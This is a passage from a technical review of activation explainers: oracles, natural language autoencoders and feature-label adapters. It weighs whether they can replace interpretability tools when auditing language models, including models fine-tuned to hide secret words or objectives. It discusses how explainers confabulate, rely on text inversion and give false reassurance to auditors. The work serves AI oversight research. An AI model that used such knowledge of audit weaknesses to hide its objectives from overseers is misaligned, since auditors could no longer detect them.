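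The untrained model had a loss of 4.834 on held-out Llama Scope features. Learning the scale $\alpha$ reduced it to 4.543, and adding the bias reduced it to 1.787. Their best adapter reached 1.619, so the bias accounts for

$$\frac{4.543 - 1.787}{4.834 - 1.619} \approx 0.86$$

of the total improvement. Pepper and colleagues give the figure as about 85%.

Another of their adapters shows that the loss depends little on the details of the vector. It multiplies $h$ by a rank-4 matrix instead of by $\alpha$, so only four numbers about each feature reach the language model. Its loss is 2.002, and it achieves 93% of the improvement that the scalar affine adapter makes with the whole vector.

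The rest of the vector can still matter. The loss is an average over all the tokens of a label, and many of those tokens belong to stock phrases such as "references to". The bias can teach the model to produce these phrases, while the meaning depends on a few words. Lowering the loss from 2.002 to 1.787 makes a correct label of ten tokens $e^{10 \times 0.215} \approx 9$ times more probable.

To test what the bias and the vector each contribute, Pepper and colleagues trained an adapter on Goodfire labels written entirely in capitals. They then varied the strength of the inserted vector while keeping the bias fixed. The table gives results for 1,000 features.

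| Scale of the vector | Descriptions in capitals | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100.0% | 12.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.9% | 28.3% |
| 1.3 | 99.4% | 40.7% |
| 2.1 | 80.1% | 42.8% |
| 3.4 | 16.8% | 38.5% |
| 5.5 | 1.4% | 24.6% |

As the scale rises from 0.5 to 1.3, the descriptions stay in capitals but the hit rate more than triples, so the bias supplies the format and the vector makes the content specific. One feature is active on event listeners and callback functions. At the lowest scale, the adapter described it as explaining a new concept, and at 1.3 and 2.1 it correctly described event handling. At the highest scale it described a preposition, so a strong vector can also overwhelm what the adapter has learned. Using the best of six scales for each feature gave a hit rate of 60.7%, almost the same as the 61.8% for an adapter trained on normal labels.

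The activation vector supplies most of the description's meaning when it is strong enough, but if it is weak or unfamiliar, the user may get a default answer from the adapter's bias that sounds just as specific. Given a zero vector, the topic-trained adapter for Llama tends to name Russian writers and film-makers, and the one for Qwen-2.5-7B names rock bands and musicians. If the Llama adapter describes an activation as a Russian novelist, the user should check how often it gives that answer for a zero vector.

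Descriptions that rely on the adapter's bias can also do well on some scores. On the 70B model, Pepper and colleagues looked at the features where the best description differed most between detection and generation scoring. For the scalar affine adapter, the descriptions that scored best on detection were produced at a median scale of 0.8, compared with 2.1 for those that scored best on generation. The bias has more influence at low scales, so in these extreme cases a fairly generic description can pass a detection test.

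### Answering from recovered text

When the vector is a whole activation, text inversion becomes possible. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues first checked whether popular tests of explainers can be passed without the activation. On their six kinds of factual question, an ordinary Llama model given the original text and the question, but no activations, averaged 64%, the same as the LatentQA explainer built from Llama.

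They then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to reach this score. They trained a second Llama model to reconstruct passages from activations, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text. This inverter reconstructed the text from layer 15 activations, and an ordinary Llama model then answered the question from the reconstructed text without seeing the activations. The table compares the scores of this procedure and the explainer on the same layer, as percentages.

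| Question | Explainer with activations | Original text only | Recovered text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 78 | 82 | 82 |
| Food's country of origin | 30 | 58 | 59 |
| Athlete's position | 68 | 59 | 58 |
| Athlete's sport | 83 | 76 | 76 |
| Product's company | 66 | 67 | 68 |
| Star's constellation | 42 | 43 | 42 |
| Average | 61 | 64 | 64 |

The recovered text is as useful as the original for these questions. Inversion also works fairly well from a single token's activation. The same procedure averaged 31% with T5-Base, a much smaller model, as the inverter. Patchscopes, an untrained method, averaged 38%, but it generates one answer for each layer of the interpreting model and counts as correct if any of those answers is correct.

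These results show that an explainer could answer by recovering the input text, but not that it does. A target model that reads about the United States may already represent the dollar, and an explainer that read that representation directly would get the same score. The test cannot distinguish between these two methods, so it is weak evidence that an explainer reads anything beyond the input.

On the two questions about athletes, the explainer scores 7 and 10 points higher than answers based on recovered text, although Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues write that inversion always does better when both methods use a single layer. The explainer's lead is probably not due to shorter answers, even though only the first 20 tokens count. A Llama model trained to answer LatentQA questions from text, whose answers are presumably just as short, scored only 52% and 39% on the recovered text. The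 activations may therefore contain information that the recovered text lacks, such as what the target model recalls about the athlete.

### Invented answers and missed concepts

An explainer can also fill gaps with its own knowledge. In the test with invented people, part of the explainer's success came from names alone. When each person's attributes fitted their name, the explainer averaged 33%. A model that had never learned about these people and received no activations still averaged 15%, and it got 36% of the countries right.

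Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues found that the explainer's answers on the version with shuffled attributes matched the original attributes more often than the shuffled ones. The explainer was describing a typical person with that name rather than what the target had learned.

Activation oracles face the same risk. The training mixture that Karvonen and colleagues describe pairs each question with an answer, so an oracle gets little practice in replying that an activation doesn't contain the information. An unsure oracle can keep its loss low by giving a vague answer that fits many activations or a specific answer that is common in its training data, and the user can't tell from either answer that the oracle found nothing.

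An explainer may also fail to name a concept that is present in the activations. In the Taboo test, the oracle trained only on LatentQA found the secret word far more often from a single token's activation than from the whole prompt's activations, so its failures on the whole prompt don't mean that the word was missing.

An explainer can miss different concepts depending on the layer it reads. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained an autoencoder on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B and applied it to versions of the model that hide a secret word. For six words, including "snow", "ship" and "moon", the autoencoder revealed the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24, even though it had never trained on early layers. A user who asked only about layer 24 could wrongly conclude that the model didn't represent the word. Bazzani and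 Mossing improved the results by giving the autoencoder activations from 28 layers at once.

When an explainer doesn't give the right answer, this shows that it failed to read the activation only if another method can find the information there. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained linear probes to identify the invented people's attributes from the target's activations. The probes averaged only 25%, about the same as the explainer fine-tuned on the same facts. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a score this low leaves it unclear whether the activations contained the facts in a readable form.

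### Confabulation in natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders invent details for a different reason. They are trained to reconstruct the activation, and a false detail may hardly affect the reconstruction. Denamganaï measured this on one released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using activations from real user conversations.

The experiment treats the verbaliser's own explanation as true and compares it with alternatives. The reconstructor turns each candidate text $c$ into an activation, and its score is the cosine similarity to the real one,

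$$s(c, h) = \cos(\mathrm{AR}(c), h).$$

The first test compared the right explanation with explanations of other conversations, and the right one scored higher in all 320 comparisons. In the second test, another language model changed a single claim in the right explanation and left nearly all the other words alone. For example, it changed trademark compliance to copyright in an explanation of what the user was asking about. The original scored higher in only 60.2% of these comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 points across 35 conversations. The 95% interval, 47 to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

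Denamganaï could pick out a conversation's activation from among 40 almost as often with the altered texts (94.9%) as with the originals (95.0%). An explanation can therefore be specific enough to single out its activation and still contain a false claim.

Training doesn't remove such claims because they barely change the reward. The reconstructor normally misses the real activation by about 22 degrees. Making one claim in an explanation false increased this error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees. Rewording a true explanation therefore lowers the reward about 30 times as much as making one of its claims false.

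The reconstructor's poor results on the altered texts are unlikely to be due to the outside model's unfamiliar wording. When that model reworded explanations without changing their meaning, the median damage to reconstruction was only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's explanation.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that the original explanation is true, since autoencoders are known for confabulating. If the edited claim was already false, the reconstructor has to choose between two falsehoods and will presumably be right half the time. Let $\pi$ be the share of edited claims that were true to begin with. The success rate on those claims is then

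$$0.5 + \frac{0.602 - 0.5}{\pi},$$

or about 65% if $\pi$ is 0.7. That is still far below the perfect score on explanations of other conversations. The experiment covers only one autoencoder and only claims about the conversation, which anyone with the transcript could check. Denamganaï did not test how well a reader with only the transcript would do, or whether claims about the model's plans or intentions fare any better.

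Longer training does not solve the problem. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 autoencoders through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Scores on all the evaluations rose sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstruction reward kept rising, and the autoencoders kept getting better at revealing secret words and at naming concepts the experimenters had injected into the activations. But they got worse at naming the method behind a maths answer that Qwen gave without written reasoning, and at revealing when a passage of prose was written.

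Bazzani and Mossing suggest that explanations have limited room, so details that help reconstruction push out details that would help an auditor. They point out that an autoencoder could also satisfy its objective by repeating the input text word for word (text inversion).

Their results also contain some evidence that explanations go beyond the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify the period of a book, the age group of a blogger or the native language of an essay writer. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with the autoencoder's descriptions of a few activations than with the text. This suggests that the activations contain information missing from Qwen's answers about the text. This isn't conclusive, because the verbaliser may have become better than Qwen at inferring such attributes from recovered text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text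 alone, so the text contains clues that Qwen doesn't use.

Another of their tests resembles the example of the solver and the copier. Qwen answers 30 exam questions in which a black square marks the correct option, then one in which the square marks a wrong option. When Qwen gets the last question wrong, a judge reads the autoencoder's description and decides whether the square caused the mistake. The judge's decision is checked by running Qwen again without the square. After the first 100 training steps, neither longer training nor any of the changes to the autoencoder's design clearly improved the judge's score. The activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the square.

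Bazzani and Mossing added 50 training steps in which a judge rewarded the autoencoders for claims it could verify and penalised them for false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially, but the autoencoders became less sensitive to injected concepts. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. The judge can also only verify claims about the text, so the reward favours statements that a reader of the text could have made.

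### Which of these failures affect explainers trained on tools

This weakness of autoencoders should affect explainers trained on tool outputs less, because cross-entropy compares the explainer's answer with the tool's word by word. If the correct label says "trademark" and the explainer gives a higher probability to "copyright", the loss rises, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction reward would barely change. The benefit depends on the quality of the labels. A label that mentions only "legal terms" doesn't train the explainer to distinguish the two words, and a wrong label trains it to produce the wrong one.

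The scoring can be less strict than the training. Li and colleagues' judge gives most of the credit to a description close to the label, so a description of copyright disputes might score well for a feature active only on trademarks. An explainer could therefore have a high average similarity score and still get one word wrong in many of its descriptions.

Longer training could also hurt a tool-trained explainer, but for a different reason, by making it copy the labels' style and mistakes more closely. The decline that Bazzani and Mossing measured shows only that an explainer can get better at its training objective while becoming less useful to an auditor. It doesn't show when this will happen with feature labels.

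The risk of guessing differs between the tools. A patching explainer chooses between two fixed sentences, so it has little room to invent details, but the other clues in its prompt let it keep most of its score without the activation. An explainer of SAE features has no text to rely on, and the capitals experiment shows that its explanations depend on the vector. The risk is higher when a user gives the same explainer a whole activation, because it can then recover the topic of the passage and add what it learned about that topic in training. Pepper and colleagues argue that their smallest adapters have too little capacity to learn such shortcuts, but restricting the adapter doesn't remove the knowledge already in the frozen language model.

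## What an explainer must pass before it replaces the tool

Suppose a laboratory wants to stop running an interpretability tool and use an explainer's answers instead. The argument that it can do so has five premises:

1. The tool's output is correct.
2. On a test, the explainer's answers match that output.
3. The test resembles the cases on which the laboratory will use the explainer.
4. Where the use requires it, the match depends on the activation.
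5. The laboratory can catch the errors that remain, or can tolerate them.

The argument applies separately to each tool and each use, because an explainer could be good enough for sorting features by topic but useless for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

### Objections to each premise

Automatic labels are often wrong, so the tool itself is a doubtful standard for feature descriptions. Even a label that correctly predicts where a feature is active may describe only something that often occurs with the feature's real trigger. Such a label can fail when the data change, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The remedy is to score labels on texts from a different source and, where possible, to intervene on the model. In their example, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and researchers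 traced its answer, "Austin", to a feature for Texas. When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the first feature had not stood for Texas, the swap would probably have failed.

An explainer can match the tool on average and still get wrong the details that a user needs. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) therefore uses separate questions for the gist and the details of a passage, and compares the names and numbers in the recovered text with those in the original. For feature labels, it would also help to have the tool label each feature twice, from different excerpts. The similarity of the two labels would show how much of an explainer's disagreement with the tool is noise.

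An explainer that matches the tool well on a test may not do so in real use. On held-out features, Li and colleagues' explainer built from Qwen looked almost as good as the one built from the target model, and most of the gap appeared only on other kinds of vector. The test cases should therefore differ from the training cases in the same ways that real cases will, with each kind of case as common in the test as in use.

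An explainer that guesses well from the text is good enough for predicting ordinary behaviour, but finding out what fine-tuning has changed requires answers that depend on the activation. In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested publicly released oracles for Qwen3 and attributed many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion. The forum version, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes an experiment on facts that the target model censors. The oracle started as a copy of that model, so it already knew the facts, and it answered more readily when it received no activations. Removing the activation, or swapping it for another, exposes successes that don't depend on it.

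To deal with the remaining errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise users to treat an autoencoder's explanations as hypotheses and verify them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that this works for claims about ordinary behaviour, where users need it least, but not for claims about hidden objectives. Researchers know a hidden objective only if they planted it in a test model, so they have no known answer to check against in a production model. The objection has less force against explainers trained on tools, because a laboratory can run a patching experiment on a production model and compare the result with the explainer's prediction. The objection applies again if the laboratory treats the prediction as evidence of something broader, such as what the model intends.

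### Splits that rule out particular shortcuts

A random split leaves near-copies of the test features in the training set. To remove them, an experimenter could group features that point in similar directions, across all layers and dictionaries, and put each group entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Features A and C end up in the same group if both resemble B, even if they have little in common with each other, so a loose similarity threshold can produce a group that contains much of the dictionary. Scores at several thresholds would show whether the result depends on this choice.

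For patching, the same rule keeps together all cases from one pair of sentences, and all sentences that share a template or relation.

For a new version of the target, the difficulty of the test depends on how much the model has changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measures this with the activation shift. It compares the fine-tuned and original models' activations for the same prompt $x$ and token position $p$, and divides the mean squared difference by the variance $\sigma^2$ of the original model's activations across neutral prompts:

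$$\text{shift}(x,p) = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}\big(h_p(x;\theta_{\mathrm{ft}}),\ h_p(x;\theta_{\mathrm{orig}})\big)}{\sigma^2}.$$

A shift of 0 means fine-tuning left the activation unchanged, and a shift of 1 means it moved the activation about as far as neutral prompts typically differ from one another. If a laboratory plotted an explainer's score against the shift, it could see how large an update the explainer can handle before it needs retraining. The measure applies to a single position, so it can reveal a local change that an average over many texts would hide.

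None of these splits shows that the explainer reads the activation, because a new feature, sentence or model version can still come with text that reveals the answer. Showing this requires cases where the text is the same but the correct answers differ. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this by applying a verbaliser trained on the original model, unchanged, to Taboo versions of four base models. When three versions of one base model process the same user message, the verbaliser gives three different answers, which text inversion cannot explain.

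Explainers can also fail this kind of test. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues compared a target model that had learned invented facts with one that had not, and their fine-tuned explainer did about equally well on both.

Replacing an activation about Rome with one about Madrid would supply matched pairs for patching, because the sentence in the prompt stays the same while the correct answer changes.

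The table lists the splits, what each one rules out as the reason for a good score, and who has used it.

| What the test holds out | What a good score then cannot come from | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of similar features, across layers and dictionaries | Labels of near-duplicates | Not reported; Pepper and colleagues tested a second dictionary without removing similar features |
| Whole layers | Separate rules for each training layer | Karvonen and colleagues, for questions about text; not reported for SAE features |
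| Kinds of vector | A skill limited to the training kind | Li and colleagues; Pepper and colleagues; De Schamphelaere and colleagues |
| Sources of text | Familiar topics and styles | *Faithful Activation Verbalization* |
| Sentence templates and relations | Known answers to related sentences | Not reported |
| Question wordings | Familiar phrases | Not reported separately from new tasks |
| Question types | Practice on the same question | Karvonen and colleagues; Karvonen, Ong and colleagues |
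| Versions of the target | A fit to the original weights only | Karvonen and colleagues; *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* |
| Model families | A fit to one model's coordinates | *Universal Activation Verbalizer*, after training a new adapter |
| Nothing: same text, different internals | Text inversion or guessing from the prompt | *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens*; Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues; Bauer and colleagues, with the same tokens after different contexts |

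In practice, an explainer faces several kinds of change at once. If a laboratory updates its model and then examines a new layer, its explainer must handle both changes together, and passing a separate test for each doesn't guarantee that it can. An explainer that will only ever describe one dictionary of one fixed model doesn't need to pass tests on other models.

### Balanced test sets and natural frequencies

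Li and colleagues balanced their patching data because most patches leave the output unchanged, while patches at certain combinations of token and layer always change it. After filtering, the output changes in 51% of the test cases for Llama-3.1-8B.

Balancing makes shortcuts harder to learn, but it also makes the test unlike normal use. Let $\pi$ be the share of patches that change the output in normal use. Let the sensitivity $s$ be the share of real changes that the explainer predicts, and the specificity $c$ the share of unchanged cases that it predicts correctly. The share of its predicted changes that are real, called the precision, is

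$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

Suppose an explainer has a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. On a balanced test set, 80% of the changes it predicts are real. But if only 10% of patches change the output in normal use, then 100 of every 1,000 patches do, and the explainer predicts 80 of them. It also wrongly predicts a change for 180 of the other 900, so only 80 of its 260 predicted changes (about 31%) are real. At the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of almost 98% for 80% of its predicted changes to be real.

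Overall accuracy is no better as a guide. The explainer is right in 80% of these cases, but always answering "unchanged" would be right in 90% and would detect no changes.

The 80% is realistic, because the Qwen explainer's has-changed F1 of 80.2 implies roughly these rates if its errors fall evenly on both classes of a balanced test set. The 10% is only an assumption, because Li and colleagues report only that most patches did not change the output. They could have counted how often a patch did, since they searched every block of layers and every token position before filtering.

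Even with the right value of $\pi$, the formula may give the wrong answer, because filtering also changes which cases are in the test. If an explainer does better at some token positions than others, its sensitivity and specificity depend on how often each position occurs. The simplest solution is to train on balanced data but test on an unfiltered random sample of the patches that users would run.

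### AObench and the choice of questions

Bauer and colleagues built AObench, a set of 11 tasks for comparing activation oracles. Some tasks have a definite answer, such as a number in an arithmetic problem or the answer the target would give to an exam question if interrupted mid-reasoning. In others, a language model judges whether the oracle's description is specific and whether it contains invented details. One task, "Not Just Reading Tokens", gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different text and checks whether its answers differ meaningfully.

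Bauer and colleagues propose two principles for the oracles' training data. Solvability means the activation plausibly contains what the oracle needs to answer the question. Targetedness means the oracle can't answer by text inversion. To satisfy both, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoning written by the target model. Claude split the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations.

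Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the chance-adjusted AObench score from 0.244 to 0.310. With all of Bauer and colleagues' changes to the training method, it reached 0.435, and a separate score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. They write that the oracles still hallucinate frequently, and warn that the judges are noisy and that several scores depend on prompt wording.

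The two principles, solvability and targetedness, are just as useful for testing an explainer trained on tools. If the activation doesn't contain the answer, a low score doesn't measure how well the explainer reads activations. Li and colleagues' patching questions do well on solvability, because the inserted activation affects the outcome directly, but badly on targetedness, because the explainer keeps most of its score without that activation.

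If a language model rates a question as hard to answer from text, that rating should be checked. Bauer and colleagues once trained a comparison model on all the preceding text instead of activations, and it performed about as well as the oracle, though they are too unsure of that run to treat it as strong evidence. In other experiments, oracles trained on narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

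But an auditor who supplies too few activations could reject an oracle that would have been useful. When asked why the target was about to revise its reasoning, an existing oracle scored 2.10 out of 5 with the last 50 activations, more than Qwen3-8B scored with the full text. With only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

The choice of metric also matters. On a sycophancy test, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.83, because it answered "No" to almost everything yet gave "Yes" a higher probability when "Yes" was correct. Bauer and colleagues therefore recommend AUROC, which fairly measures what the oracle can detect. But AUROC doesn't depend on how common positive cases are, so it can't reveal low precision. It also doesn't determine how high the probability of "Yes" must be before the laboratory acts on it. Before the oracle replaces a tool,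 someone has to set that threshold with labelled cases and then measure precision at the natural frequency of positive cases.

### Confidence estimates

If an explainer gave reliable confidence estimates with its answers, a laboratory could accept the high-confidence answers and run the tool on the rest. Confidence estimates are well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

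*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five methods of estimating confidence on the Taboo task, using four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters, 20 secret words, and 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and AUROC measures how often a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Each range covers the four oracles.

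| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer word | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

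The confidence score that an oracle writes is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is right. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher scores, on average, to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

The best method is forced choice, which scores each of the 20 candidate words directly and takes the most probable. With it, the more confident half of every oracle's answers was at least 90% correct. Forced choice also raises accuracy, because an oracle that writes freely often answers with a generic word such as "secret" or "password", which forced choice excludes.

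But forced choice requires a list of candidates, and in this test the right word was always among the 20 listed. If it were missing, the method would still pick a word from the list, and it could give that wrong word high confidence because the confidences always add up to 100% across the list.

An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates or labelled examples. For this case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using agreement among sampled answers as the confidence estimate. Its AUROC may be higher in their test than it would be in a real audit, because almost none of the wrong free-text answers named any of the candidate words. Many were generic words or blanks, which are less dangerous than specific wrong answers because an auditor could discard them without a confidence estimate.

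Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of layer. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with those from three-quarters of the way through. Torrielli and colleagues could choose the better layer for three of the oracles because they knew the secret words, but an auditor often won't have examples with known answers.

Bauer and colleagues also used agreement between samples to filter answers on the Taboo task. Without a filter, 46.6% of their oracle's answers were right. When they kept only cases in which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% of the answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases remained. A laboratory that followed this rule would still have to run the tool on about four-fifths of its cases, and about one in 18 of the answers it accepted would be wrong.

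Torrielli and colleagues tested only oracles trained with Karvonen and colleagues' method, so these figures may not apply to explainers trained on tools. Forced choice should suit patching, where the prompt lists the possible answers. Feature descriptions are harder, because two samples can express the same meaning in different words and someone has to decide whether they agree.

### Screening with the explainer, checking with the tool

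A laboratory can also use both. The explainer answers every case, and the tool then checks every high-stakes case and a random sample of the rest. If the explainer's true error rate is $e$, the chance that $n$ random checks find no error is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

If the error rate is 1%, the chance of finding no errors falls below 5% at 299 random checks. About 300 random checks without an error therefore support an error rate below 1% at 95% confidence. If the sample contains one error, the laboratory needs 473 checks to support the same claim.

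Current explainers would probably fall far short of this standard. An explainer that is wrong a fifth of the time would make about 60 errors in 300 checks. Those checks would still be enough to estimate its error rate to within about 5 percentage points.

The random sample has to come from the cases the laboratory is working on, and it needs renewing when the target or the kind of question changes. Staff can sensibly check answers that look odd as well, but including those checks in the random sample would bias the estimate.

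Random checks are much weaker when the laboratory is looking for something rare. Suppose it searches a dictionary of 131,072 features for those related to deception, and the explainer flags 2,000. The tool checks all of these and 300 random features from the rest, and finds none that the explainer missed. Almost 1% of the roughly 129,000 unflagged features could still be related to deception, or up to about 1,290 features. To support the claim that the explainer missed fewer than 100, the tool would have to check about 3,900 random unflagged features without finding one related to deception.

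How much money this procedure saves depends on the tool. At Paulo and colleagues' price for detection scoring, checking the 2,300 features costs about $14, compared with $770 for the whole dictionary. With the older simulation method, checking the whole dictionary would cost between $4,700 and $24,500, so the saving would be much larger. The procedure still saves nothing on single patching questions.

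### The case for wider use

Li and colleagues do not propose replacing the tools. They believe that a model's explanations of itself will "always remain complementary" to methods that examine its internals or run experiments, and that users must validate these explanations by more rigorous means when the stakes are high. They also worry that more accurate explanations could lead people to rely on them too heavily. But they argue that explainers could save computation and labour, and give more people access to explanations.

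Karvonen and colleagues are more optimistic about what training can achieve. They write that activation oracles generalise far beyond their training data, and that simply adding more, and more varied, data improves them. Even the critical forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* attributes the present limits to training data and methods rather than to a fundamental limit. It recommends training oracles on the target model's own reasoning and training them to admit uncertainty.

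The best argument for using explainers more widely is that nobody will run the tools on most cases. Šekrst and Geld, critics of unverified explanations, concede that intervention does not scale. An analysis like the one for Dallas takes a lot of work for each prompt, while a production model has millions of features and people use it billions of times a day. In nearly all of those cases, the alternative to an explainer is no explanation, and a description that is right four times out of five may well be better than none.

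Whether an explainer should replace the tool depends on what the laboratory does with a wrong answer. A false alarm leads to one unnecessary run of the tool. False reassurance can do far more harm, and Šekrst and Geld fear that a regulator will treat the absence of a worrying explanation as proof that the model is safe. Using an explainer to decide where to run the tool is therefore much easier to justify than using it to decide where not to. In the patching example with 1,000 cases, 97% of the "unchanged" predictions are correct, but a laboratory that trusted all of them would miss a fifth of the real changes.
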